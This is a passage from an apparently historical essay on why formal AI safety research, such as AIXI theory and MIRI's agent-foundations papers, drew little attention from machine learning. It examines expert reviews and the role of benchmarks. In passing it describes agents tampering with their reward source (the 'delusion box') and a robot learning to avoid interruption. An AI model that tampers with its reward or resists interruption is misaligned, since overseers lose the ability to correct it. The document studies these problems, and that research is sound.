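The other way to make the model computable is to limit the programs it considers. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) calls uncomputability the model's major drawback and describes a version, AIXI*tl*, that does at least as well as any agent with a program of at most *l* bits and a computing time of at most *t* per step. AIXI*tl*'s own computing time per step is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For *l* = 100, which is about a dozen characters of text, a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years per decision, even with *t* = 1. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. An agent with four actions and sixteen possible observations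 has 64 combinations to consider at each step, and about a billion billion if it looks ten steps ahead.

### A limit on the total error, but no dates

Solomonoff's main theorem still limits the predictor's total error. Suppose some probability rule, unknown to the predictor, generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, take the difference between the true and predicted probabilities of a zero, and square it. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the expected total of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is less than ½ × ln 2 × *K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule.

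For an environment that a 1,000-bit program can describe, the total error is about 347. Veness and colleagues' version gives about 693 because they count the error for both possible outcomes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the theorem with an added constant that depends on the choice of universal computer. Still, the total error is finite however long the sequence runs, and the predictor needs no advance information about the environment.

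An engineer would want to know how good the next prediction is. If the next bit is certain to be 1 and the predictor gives it a 50% chance, the squared error is 0.25. A total of 347 allows nearly 1,400 errors of that size, or 347 confident predictions that are completely wrong. These errors could all come at the start, or they could come much later. Consider an environment that outputs a trillion zeros and then only ones. Its program is hardly longer than one that outputs only zeros, because "a trillion" is short to write down. After a trillion zeros, the predictor gives a very high probability to another zero, but the next bit is a one.

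Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, accept that in general nobody can say anything useful about the predictor's accuracy at a particular time, because it has to cover every computable environment. They contrast this with independent data from a single source, where the error after *n* examples typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of *n*.

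Guarantees of that kind were familiar in machine learning. If a researcher tests an image classifier on 10,000 new photographs, drawn independently from one source, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with a probability of at least 95% that the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. With 40,000 photographs the margin is 0.7. The researcher can work out how many photographs to collect, but must assume that future photographs will come from the same source. Solomonoff's theorem needs no such assumption, but its limit on the total error depends on *K*, which is uncomputable, so someone with a real environment can't find out whether that limit is 347 or three million.

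Chernov and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by bounding the errors that remain after a predictor has seen some data. If a predictor sees the same complicated colour picture, 512 pixels square, again and again, the original theorem allows for millions of errors, because describing the picture takes about 6.3 million bits. Any sensible predictor would expect the same picture after seeing it a few times, and the new bound allows only a small, fixed number of errors from then on, though it still depends on quantities that nobody can compute.

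### The case for solving the problem with unlimited computing first

Safety researchers knew all this and thought it was the right place to start. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the fullest defence in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter with a very simple goal, making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows what program it should run. For many other tasks, people know in principle what to do and lack only a big enough computer. For example, a program could answer questions about pictures by trying every hypothesis about how the questions and scores arise, roughly as AIXI does, though this would be hopelessly slow. Soares wanted MIRI to work on problems that nobody could solve even in principle.

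The diamond problem is hard because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the agent will see and how much reward it will get, and AIXI never examines how those programs work. An agent built to maximize diamond has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and keep track of them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller things. A reward signal avoids this difficulty, but Soares points out that an agent searching for the highest score will probably find a way to tamper with whatever produces the score, which is the same problem as the delusion box.

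His historical example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He was right (it contained a man), but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess at all. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by examining every continuation. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion almost half a century later, did not examine every continuation, but Soares thinks that a person with only Poe's understanding was not ready to write a practical chess program. Similarly, probability theory is useful to everyone who builds a probabilistic reasoner, even though nobody builds a perfect one.

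Soares also responded to people who preferred testing to proof. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a program to evolve an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. Soares argued that a much cleverer search would find stranger solutions, so designers need to understand why it would produce only acceptable ones.

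Yudkowsky was blunter about the timetable in a 2016 email, excerpted in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that the work begins when people stop joking about who holds the off switch and see that it is an open problem. Then comes a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and "much later" one that works with the machine learning methods in use by then. He said that Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference had completely failed to work, but he still counted it as a lot of progress. He expected the techniques people eventually used to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and he expected that the complicated parts of the proofs would not carry over to real systems.

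This is a good argument for doing the research, but it gave machine learning researchers little reason to read it. On Yudkowsky's own schedule, someone training networks in 2014 could learn little from these papers beyond the fact that a problem existed. Supporters of the work were also unclear about what the theorems were useful for. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found four cases for MIRI's programme, which rest on partly conflicting assumptions. The most modest is that the work produces some useful insights along the way, and the most ambitious is that it will yield a theory precise enough to predict what any AI system will do. Rice and Manheim add that none of the academic disciplines the programme touches had embraced or fully evaluated it.

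### What the limit leaves out

Chess is also an example against uncomputable models. Specifying a search of every continuation was the easy part, and Shannon's paper went straight on to ways of playing with limited time. The decades of work that followed were about choosing which continuations to ignore. If intelligence is mostly the ability to do well with too little time and data, a model with unlimited amounts of both leaves out what it is supposed to model. Uther gave Kruel much the same answer.

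Some safety problems may exist only because computing resources are limited. For example, a neural network can learn a shortcut that works on its training photographs but fails on others. AIXI keeps every explanation that fits the data, so it cannot fail in quite this way, and researchers cannot learn how to prevent the failure by studying it.

A guarantee that holds only in the limit also does not rule out damage before then. According to Ring and Orseau, the knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box, but it could still use the box for a long time first. This matters little for a program that plays a game millions of times, but is a serious problem when one mistake can do great damage.

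The most awkward objection came from within the field. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examined what happens if the designers choose an unlucky universal computer, which changes the lengths of programs and so their weights. For prediction, Solomonoff's theorem still holds with a different constant, though if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, the theorem does not even guarantee fewer than *m* errors. AIXI has no such protection. Under the paper's "dogmatic" prior, the agent gives a high probability to a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows some fixed habit, but that never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the habit, it sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary world, so the evidence never weakens its belief that departing would end all reward. It therefore keeps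 to the habit unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

A badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Leike and Hutter concluded that the existing proofs of AIXI's optimality meant little, and that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends entirely on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also describes a prior that can stop even AIXI*tl* from acting. The safety results depend on the prior too. An AIXI whose prior deters it from exploring will never find a delusion box, which is why Ring and Orseau had to assume that their agent explores enough.

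Still, results that hold only in the limit are more useful as warnings than as safety guarantees. If an agent with unlimited computing power would tamper with its reward, a faster computer won't fix the problem. Soares made a similar point in 2016, writing that a practical method probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. A proof that an agent is safe in the limit is much less useful, because a real agent never reaches the limit.

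### AIXI on small games

If researchers objected to AIXI because they couldn't run it, they should have liked a version they could run. Veness and colleagues had one by 2009, before most of the safety papers existed. They replaced the sum over all programs with a mixture of much simpler predictors, which guess the next bit from the last few. Their agent samples possible futures at random instead of examining all of them, and spends more time on the promising ones. Go programs already used this method. The agent learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man without being told the rules. AAAI, one of the main general AI conferences, published a shorter account, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, in 2010, and an established AI journal published the full one in 2011.

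The field didn't shun the people involved either. Two of the five, Joel Veness and David Silver, later co-authored DeepMind's 2015 paper on the Atari program, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. Soares reports that DeepMind's founders counted Shane Legg's thesis on AIXI among four signs that the time was right to start working on AGI. Uther was another of the five. His answer to Kruel is more informative than those of the other researchers Kruel asked about AIXI, because he had helped build the best approximation of it there was.

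The safety arguments about AIXI did not carry over to the program. Nothing an agent does in noughts and crosses can affect the channel that delivers its reward, and predictors that look at the last few bits cannot represent that channel as something to seize. A researcher could therefore understand the program fully without encountering the delusion box problem. Machine learning researchers accepted AIXI when it came as a program, but its builders had to remove the features that made AIXI interesting for safety.

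Theory conferences accepted this kind of work without an accompanying program. In 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* appeared at COLT, the main conference on learning theory, and *On the Computability of AIXI* appeared at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. In 2016, UAI gave its best student paper award to Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter for a theorem about an agent's eventual performance in a very general class of environments. Reviewers at these conferences evidently did not reject papers simply for using uncomputable models or proving guarantees that hold only in the limit.

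Practitioners also accepted methods whose guarantees held only in the limit. DeepMind's Atari program used a form of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. In 1992, Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published a classic proof that these estimates become correct if the program tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The proof does not apply to the deep networks that DeepMind used, but this did not bother practitioners because the method worked. The lack of anything to run was therefore probably a bigger obstacle for formal safety research than its theorems' lack of time bounds.

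### The off switch at UAI, and paperclips at NIPS

Orseau, by then at DeepMind, and Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents* at UAI in 2016. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it in. If the reward is 1 for fetching and 0.6 for sorting, and it rains half the time, the robot's trips outside earn an average reward of 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

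Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's choice of actions that leaves the environment unchanged. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as if it will never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning already has this property, given suitable exploration, because it updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, even if a person forced the agent to take a different one. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually took next, so interruptions affect what it learns, but a small change to the method fixes this. They also show that an ideal, uncomputable agent can be safely interruptible in any deterministic environment that a program can simulate. All of these results hold in the limit, and any increase in the frequency of interruptions must be slow enough for the agent to keep learning.

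The same conference accepted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. An agent that learns to predict other agents must start by giving some probability to what they actually do. This is difficult if the others are equally clever and are predicting it too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct a class of agents large enough to include the agents that best predict its members, using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device.

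*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, appeared at NIPS that year. It is just as formal, but everything in it is computable. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy can be found by solving a familiar kind of planning problem, in which a single agent has incomplete information about what the person wants.

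"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that a person sometimes does better by teaching the robot than by making what they like best. Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treats this as a demonstration of the person's preferences concludes that they prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, a robot that understands the person may be teaching makes 50 of each, worth 50.

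*Safely Interruptible Agents* was in the news within days, as a story about Google's "big red button". Its best-known follow-up among researchers, presented at NIPS in 2017 by El Mhamdi and colleagues in Lausanne, extended the work to several learners at once. It built on the part about ordinary learning methods, not the part about the ideal agent. This is an unusually clean test of whether uncomputability put researchers off, because the two parts share authors, venue and subject and differ mainly in whether anyone can run the agent, but it is only one case. DeepMind later included interruptibility in its AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments.

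*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* led the Berkeley group to analyse when a robot unsure of its owner's wishes will let the owner switch it off, and to publish further papers at NIPS and ICML. However, the paper had the advantages of a famous co-author in Russell, a place at a major machine learning conference, and a basis in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour that the field had used since 2000. It still shows that machine learning reviewers would accept a mathematical paper about an AI that doesn't know what people want.

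### Formal work after safety became popular

As safety research grew, researchers took up the problems from the early papers but used little of their mathematics. Everitt and colleagues describe several later research agendas, including one from MIRI itself in 2016, as attempts to turn "lofty" AGI problems into concrete machine learning ones. They connect corrigibility, for example, with DeepMind's work on interruptibility. Leike also moved toward concrete machine learning when he joined DeepMind, where he co-authored the 2017 backflip experiment. MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left in 2024.

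Formal work did get some eminent new readers. In 2024 Bengio, who had argued with Krueger about a mailing-list post nine years earlier, wrote *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with Michael Cohen, Russell and Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. They examined the common practice of restraining a trained system by penalising it for straying from a model that imitates people. They used Solomonoff's theory to argue that even an ideal imitator is a weak restraint, because in unfamiliar situations it has to give some probability to simple behaviour that no person would show, and then tested the idea on a language model. Bengio's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it, also relies on a limit, since its answers should approach those of an ideal reasoner as computing power grows.

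Other new work aims for more practical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose many authors include Bengio and Russell, proposes that each system come with a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a proof or bound that a checker can verify. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, but it can be checked for a particular system.

The older theory has gained much less. In his book on AIXI, Hutter asked how quickly Solomonoff's predictor learns a pattern that fixes only some of the bits in a sequence, such as every second one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, two mathematicians in Moscow, showed that its total error on those bits can grow without limit, though very slowly. Previous work had established only that the errors eventually vanish, and even this relied on a proof cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public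 version.

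## What expert reviewers said when asked to read the papers

Few outsiders have read this mathematics as closely as Bauwens and Kuznetsov did. In 2016, however, Open Philanthropy asked a group of computer scientists to read some of it and write down what they thought, because the funder was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found MIRI's research hard to judge. If machine learning researchers had ignored such papers only because they never came across them, the reviewers should have liked at least some of what they read.

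### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, such as how to assign a probability to a distant digit of pi, and the fifth was about software that reasons about software like itself. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one MIRI had only presented in person. The funder, Open Philanthropy, asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what further hires might produce. It also wanted to avoid papers that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, had worked on.

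Christiano and the other three advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year, so they already thought the subject mattered. Two of the four read each written result. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. An email that Soares reprints shows that the outside reviewers judged the results' novelty, difficulty and contribution to the theory of reasoning with limited time, while only the advisers considered whether such work would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value learner in 2011 and now handled Open Philanthropy's AI grants, also spent about 100 hours on that question.

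### A probability for programs too slow to run

In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a program that could estimate how likely another program is to produce a given answer, without running it. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow such estimates, because they give every theorem a probability of 1. Any true statement about a program's output is a theorem, since a record of the program running proves it.

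If a reasoner improves its probabilities in rounds and they only have to obey the rules in the end, it could give a statement any probability, however silly, until the round in which it runs the program, and then switch to 0 or 1.

The definition that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed is stricter. Write *M*ₙ(φ) for the probability that the reasoner gives to the statement φ in round *n*. Take three lists of statements that a program can write out quickly, such that one can prove, for every *n*, that exactly one of the three statements in position *n* is true. As *n* grows, the reasoner must then satisfy

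$$M_n(\phi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n) \to 1$$

The reasoner considers statement number *n* in round *n*, perhaps long before it could work out whether the statement is true. Suppose that a program takes a number and outputs 0, outputs 1 or does neither. A reasoner that kept giving 70% to "it outputs 0" and 60% to "it outputs 1" for number after number would break the rule, even if each run of the program took centuries.

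The definition also requires the probability of a contradiction to fall to 0. A third condition requires the probabilities to converge along any list in which each statement implies the next. The first two conditions together imply that the reasoner comes to believe theorems about as fast as a quick program can list them, however long their proofs are. When a list of theorems is set beside two lists of contradictions, exactly one statement in each row is true. The contradictions' probabilities fall to 0, so the theorems' probabilities must rise to 1.

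Garrabrant and colleagues also found a method that meets the definition. In round *n* it generates 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and reads the output as a list of supposedly true statements. It accepts a list unless it finds a contradiction with what it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it is eventually accepted. The method looks for contradictions by searching all proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols. In round 10 the limit is 1,024 symbols, and even a two-symbol alphabet allows about 10³⁰⁸ strings of that length.

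The paper also acknowledges that its definition doesn't require the reasoner to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given very distant digit of pi is a 7.

### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the three finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One outside reviewer, who was working on a neighbouring problem, did not find *Inductive Coherence* particularly interesting. The reviewer noted that the paper did not discuss its doubly exponential running time, which grows as an exponential of an exponential. Someone who needed a probability soon would have to stop at an early round, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine how close that early answer was to the final one. The reviewer also saw no reason why the paper's conditions were the right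 ones for a decision-maker short of time, and no obvious way to include what that person already believed.

This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and reacted similarly: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities." The reviewer said to take this opinion with a huge grain of salt, and was enthusiastic about the general area. The second outsider wanted a natural example in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. Soares agreed that the lack of one was a weakness.

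One adviser argued that a system that misses some pattern may be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The adviser added that a system that meets the definition can still be dangerous, because the definition allows it to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time. For good research on faulty reasoning, the adviser pointed to double Q-learning, which addressed a fault in a system people were using and offered a fix they could check. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program, tends to overestimate how good its options are because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Double Q-learning, a later method, reduces this error and improved the performance of deep networks.

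All of these objections are to the method, so a researcher could accept them and still care a great deal about AI safety, as this adviser did. The first two closely match what Uther had told Kruel about AIXI four years earlier.

### One paper the reviewers admired and one they didn't

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better. It concerns a program that updates itself and must prove each new version sound before installing it. MIRI's earlier work on self-modification had found that a system cannot in general prove that its own kind of reasoning is trustworthy. The workaround is for a version that can survive *n* updates to approve one that can survive *n* − 1. Each extra update requires assuming that one more infinite set of an extremely large kind exists. Fallenstein and Kumar built this into HOL, a logic that several proof-checking programs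 use, and had the software produce the necessary proofs automatically.

The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any depth in a general-purpose proof checker. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish it in under a year. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet tried it on an actual self-updating program.

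This paper did best on quality, and an adviser agreed that it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and thought a designer who did build a theorem-proving agent could just pick a large *n*. Soares replied that a large *n* treats the symptom, which MIRI was studying to learn what was wrong with existing theories of reasoning.

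The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, had the worst reception. It is the closest to ordinary machine learning, because online learning is an established branch of the field's theory. In the standard problem, a program receives predictions from several "experts", learns the outcome, and tries to do nearly as well as the best expert. In MIRI's version, the outcomes arrive later and later, like the results of ever longer computations. The paper proves that a program can eventually match an ideal expert, if the experts include one.

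Both outside reviewers thought the paper added very little. One said that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an experienced researcher would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the results up correctly. This reviewer also found gaps in the proof serious enough that the validity of the results "cannot be established". Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review, and MIRI posted clarifications.

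The paper already had a good answer to one complaint. A specialist reviewer who had checked the proofs line by line asked why MIRI had not used the simplest standard method, which weights each expert by its record. The reviewer had missed the purpose of an example in the paper that was designed to defeat that method. In the example, outcomes come in longer and longer runs, a single coin toss decides each whole run, and the program learns nothing about a run until it is over. After a long run of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has an excellent record, so the standard method follows it with great confidence. But the next run depends on a new toss, so the right prediction is still 50%.

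### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the theorem-prover paper. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety, and agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

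Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly for reasons other than the papers. It cited its own uncertainty, MIRI's early warnings about AI whose goals differ from ours, and the many hours MIRI's staff had put into the review.

The review is the most direct evidence that the content of the papers put readers off. The reviewers had the papers in front of them, so they weren't reacting to where the papers were published or to work they hadn't seen, and the advisers already cared about the subject. But most researchers never read the papers, so weak proofs cannot have discouraged them. The reviewed papers also date from 2015 and 2016, so their faults cannot explain why so few machine learning researchers cited Ring and Orseau in 2012.

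The reviews also had no comparison group. NIPS rejected most submissions, so it was normal for a machine learning paper to leave a reviewer unimpressed. One adviser found *Inductive Coherence* much better written than the average paper they reviewed for conferences. It would have helped if the same people had read four ordinary papers under the same conditions. Finally, a single funder chose all the reviewers, and its four advisers had just published their own research programme, which started from the machine learning systems of the day.

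### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares how he expected them to turn out. Soares gave probabilities for how the outside reviewers would react to each written result, including *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.

| Result | Bad | Middling | Good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm to poor |
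| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Poor |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good |

Soares was right to expect little enthusiasm, though he underrated the theorem-prover paper, which was his largest error. He also expected the advisers to be unenthusiastic about the importance of the work for AI risk, with a 45% chance of "bad" for *Inductive Coherence* and 55% for the theorem-prover paper. MIRI thought reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, since they had no time for a long exchange with its researchers. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence against the work, and outsiders have no easy way to find out whether it is any good. A busy machine learning researcher had even less reason than Open Philanthropy to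 make the effort.

In his replies to the reviews, Soares accepted much of the criticism but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. He wrote that *Inductive Coherence* and the online learning paper were not very compelling on their own, but that MIRI was interested in how badly their two methods, one for logical links and one for frequencies, fitted together. He considered a "doubly exponential" running time progress because earlier ideal reasoners could not be computed at all. He thought that research like double Q-learning was valuable, but that the existing field would do it anyway, and that MIRI could contribute more by "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He traced the remaining disagreement largely to his beliefs that it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which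 kind of AI came first.

Soares thought reviewers would be much more impressed by *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a paper on agents that predict one another, than by the theorem-prover paper or Kosoy's draft. He put the chance that outsiders would rate it "good" at 40% or more. Open Philanthropy did not include it, possibly because it relies on reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped develop, and the funder wanted to avoid his collaborations. UAI's reviewers accepted the paper that same year, so the five results probably made MIRI's work look somewhat weaker than it was.

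### Dewey's hundred hours

Dewey is the hardest reader to dismiss, because he had written one of the early formal papers, had worked with MIRI and admired its staff, and had read the research carefully. By 2017 he thought a mature version of MIRI's theory of reasoning and decision-making had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research took place, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other research. The main alternative he had in mind was Christiano's idea of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

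He had looked for a case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped someone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real system, and had found none. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered that a much smaller benefit than MIRI hoped for.

Dewey also considered whether researchers were uninterested merely because MIRI was an outsider that wrote in an unusual way. He believed something like this had happened in philosophy, where he rated MIRI's work on decision theory highly but few professionals had taken it up. He doubted it was true in AI because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, and because some prominent AI researchers supported other subjects MIRI had promoted, including corrigibility and the problem of specifying what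 people value. That comparison is close to a natural experiment, since MIRI and its reputation were the same while the subject differed. However, corrigibility is also far easier to explain, and a researcher can quickly connect it to an ordinary reinforcement learning program.

There is some evidence that the papers were badly explained as well as unpersuasive. Early on, Dewey asked which specific failure each line of work would prevent. Soares, MIRI's director, tried to answer, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, Soares found many misunderstandings, and he later took the blame for much of the confusion. Dewey was a sympathetic expert who could question Soares privately, so a stranger with only the paper would have been even more likely to misunderstand the work.

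### Logical Induction

In September 2016, MIRI published the result that it had until then presented only in person. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the separate conditions of the earlier papers with a single one, explained using a stock market analogy. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The condition is, roughly, that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

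Both kinds of good reasoning follow from this. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "it outputs 0" at 70 cents and "it outputs 1" at 60 for the program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or does neither. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will never owe more than $1, because the two can't both be true. The trader makes at least 30 cents each time, so the reasoner has to stop. Now suppose it prices "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells every time pays out about once in ten sales and gains an average of 40 cents per sale. The prices have to move towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits. *Inductive Coherence* could not guarantee this second result.

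Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that combines all the possible traders into one large firm, limits what each trader can lose, and every day looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. In the limit its predictions are better than Solomonoff's. The objections of 2016 still apply, since it guarantees little about any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version, presented at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

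In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the sum it had decided against in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), a main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) presents the grant as a sign that the funder now had a higher opinion of its research. That is accurate in that Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of proving extremely valuable, but the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

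One excellent researcher's opinion was enough to raise a grant, but it did not persuade the field. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. A committee set the 2019 amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports no new technical review and says the funder saw the arguments for and against much as it had before.

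## Few experiments in a field that ran on benchmarks

The adviser who held up double Q-learning as good research was applying machine learning's usual standard. Anyone could run the old and new versions of the method on the same Atari games and compare the scores. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box concerned imaginary agents, so even a researcher who found it entirely convincing had nothing to run or improve.

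The shortage of experiments could explain the neglect even if nobody disliked the papers. It would also explain the neglect of non-mathematical work on the safety of advanced AI, because before 2016 hardly anyone could study the subject in a way that produced numerical results.

### What a benchmark did for a paper

A doctoral student in 2013 who needed a publication could download the ImageNet photographs and existing code, change one part of the network, and measure the error rate again. If it fell, she had a result. Her paper had to compare that result with the previous best ones and cite them, whether or not she found them interesting, and it also cited the people who had collected the photographs. A formal safety paper could collect citations only from people who had read it and wanted to discuss it, which was a much slower way to become known.

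The habit of comparing programs on benchmarks was about 25 years old by then. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it took hold after David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets on a public server so that researchers anywhere could rank their programs on the same tests.

In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language-processing researchers remembered a small field, centred on a few American institutions, in which everybody knew everybody. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work without asking for deliverables, and people judged a small demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field had grown too large for this, and some interviewees saw them as a way to keep track of progress among strangers. Formal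 safety papers suited the older arrangement better, because judging an argument about an ideal agent takes patience that strangers in a crowded field have little reason to show.

To measure what the field rewarded, Abeba Birhane and colleagues took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and marked the values that each appealed to, covering more than 3,500 sentences. Two people marked 40% of the papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, gives their agreement as 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), 87% of the papers in the 2021 version of the study appealed to performance, more than to any other value. Birhane and colleagues also found that papers hardly ever considered possible harms. Their sample skips 2010 to 2016, but the field is unlikely to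 have cared much less about performance in those years. Highly cited papers suit this question because it concerns what researchers chose to cite.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks turned machine learning into a monoculture. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts, they point to methods that faded quickly after deep learning boomed in about 2014, including boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. They blame this partly on benchmarks, which favour methods whose scores rise with more data and computing power. If only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Since the field so quickly dropped methods that had textbooks, theorems and eminent defenders, no special reason is needed to explain why it passed over a few papers about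 AIXI.

Good benchmark results could also win support for an unpopular idea. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), many researchers before 2012 thought deep networks were impractical and lacked theoretical elegance. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning professor, recalls "a lot of stigma" in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), and says minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. After years of argument had failed, AlexNet's score began to win researchers over. Formal safety research was theoretically elegant, but it had no benchmark score that could have won support in the same way.

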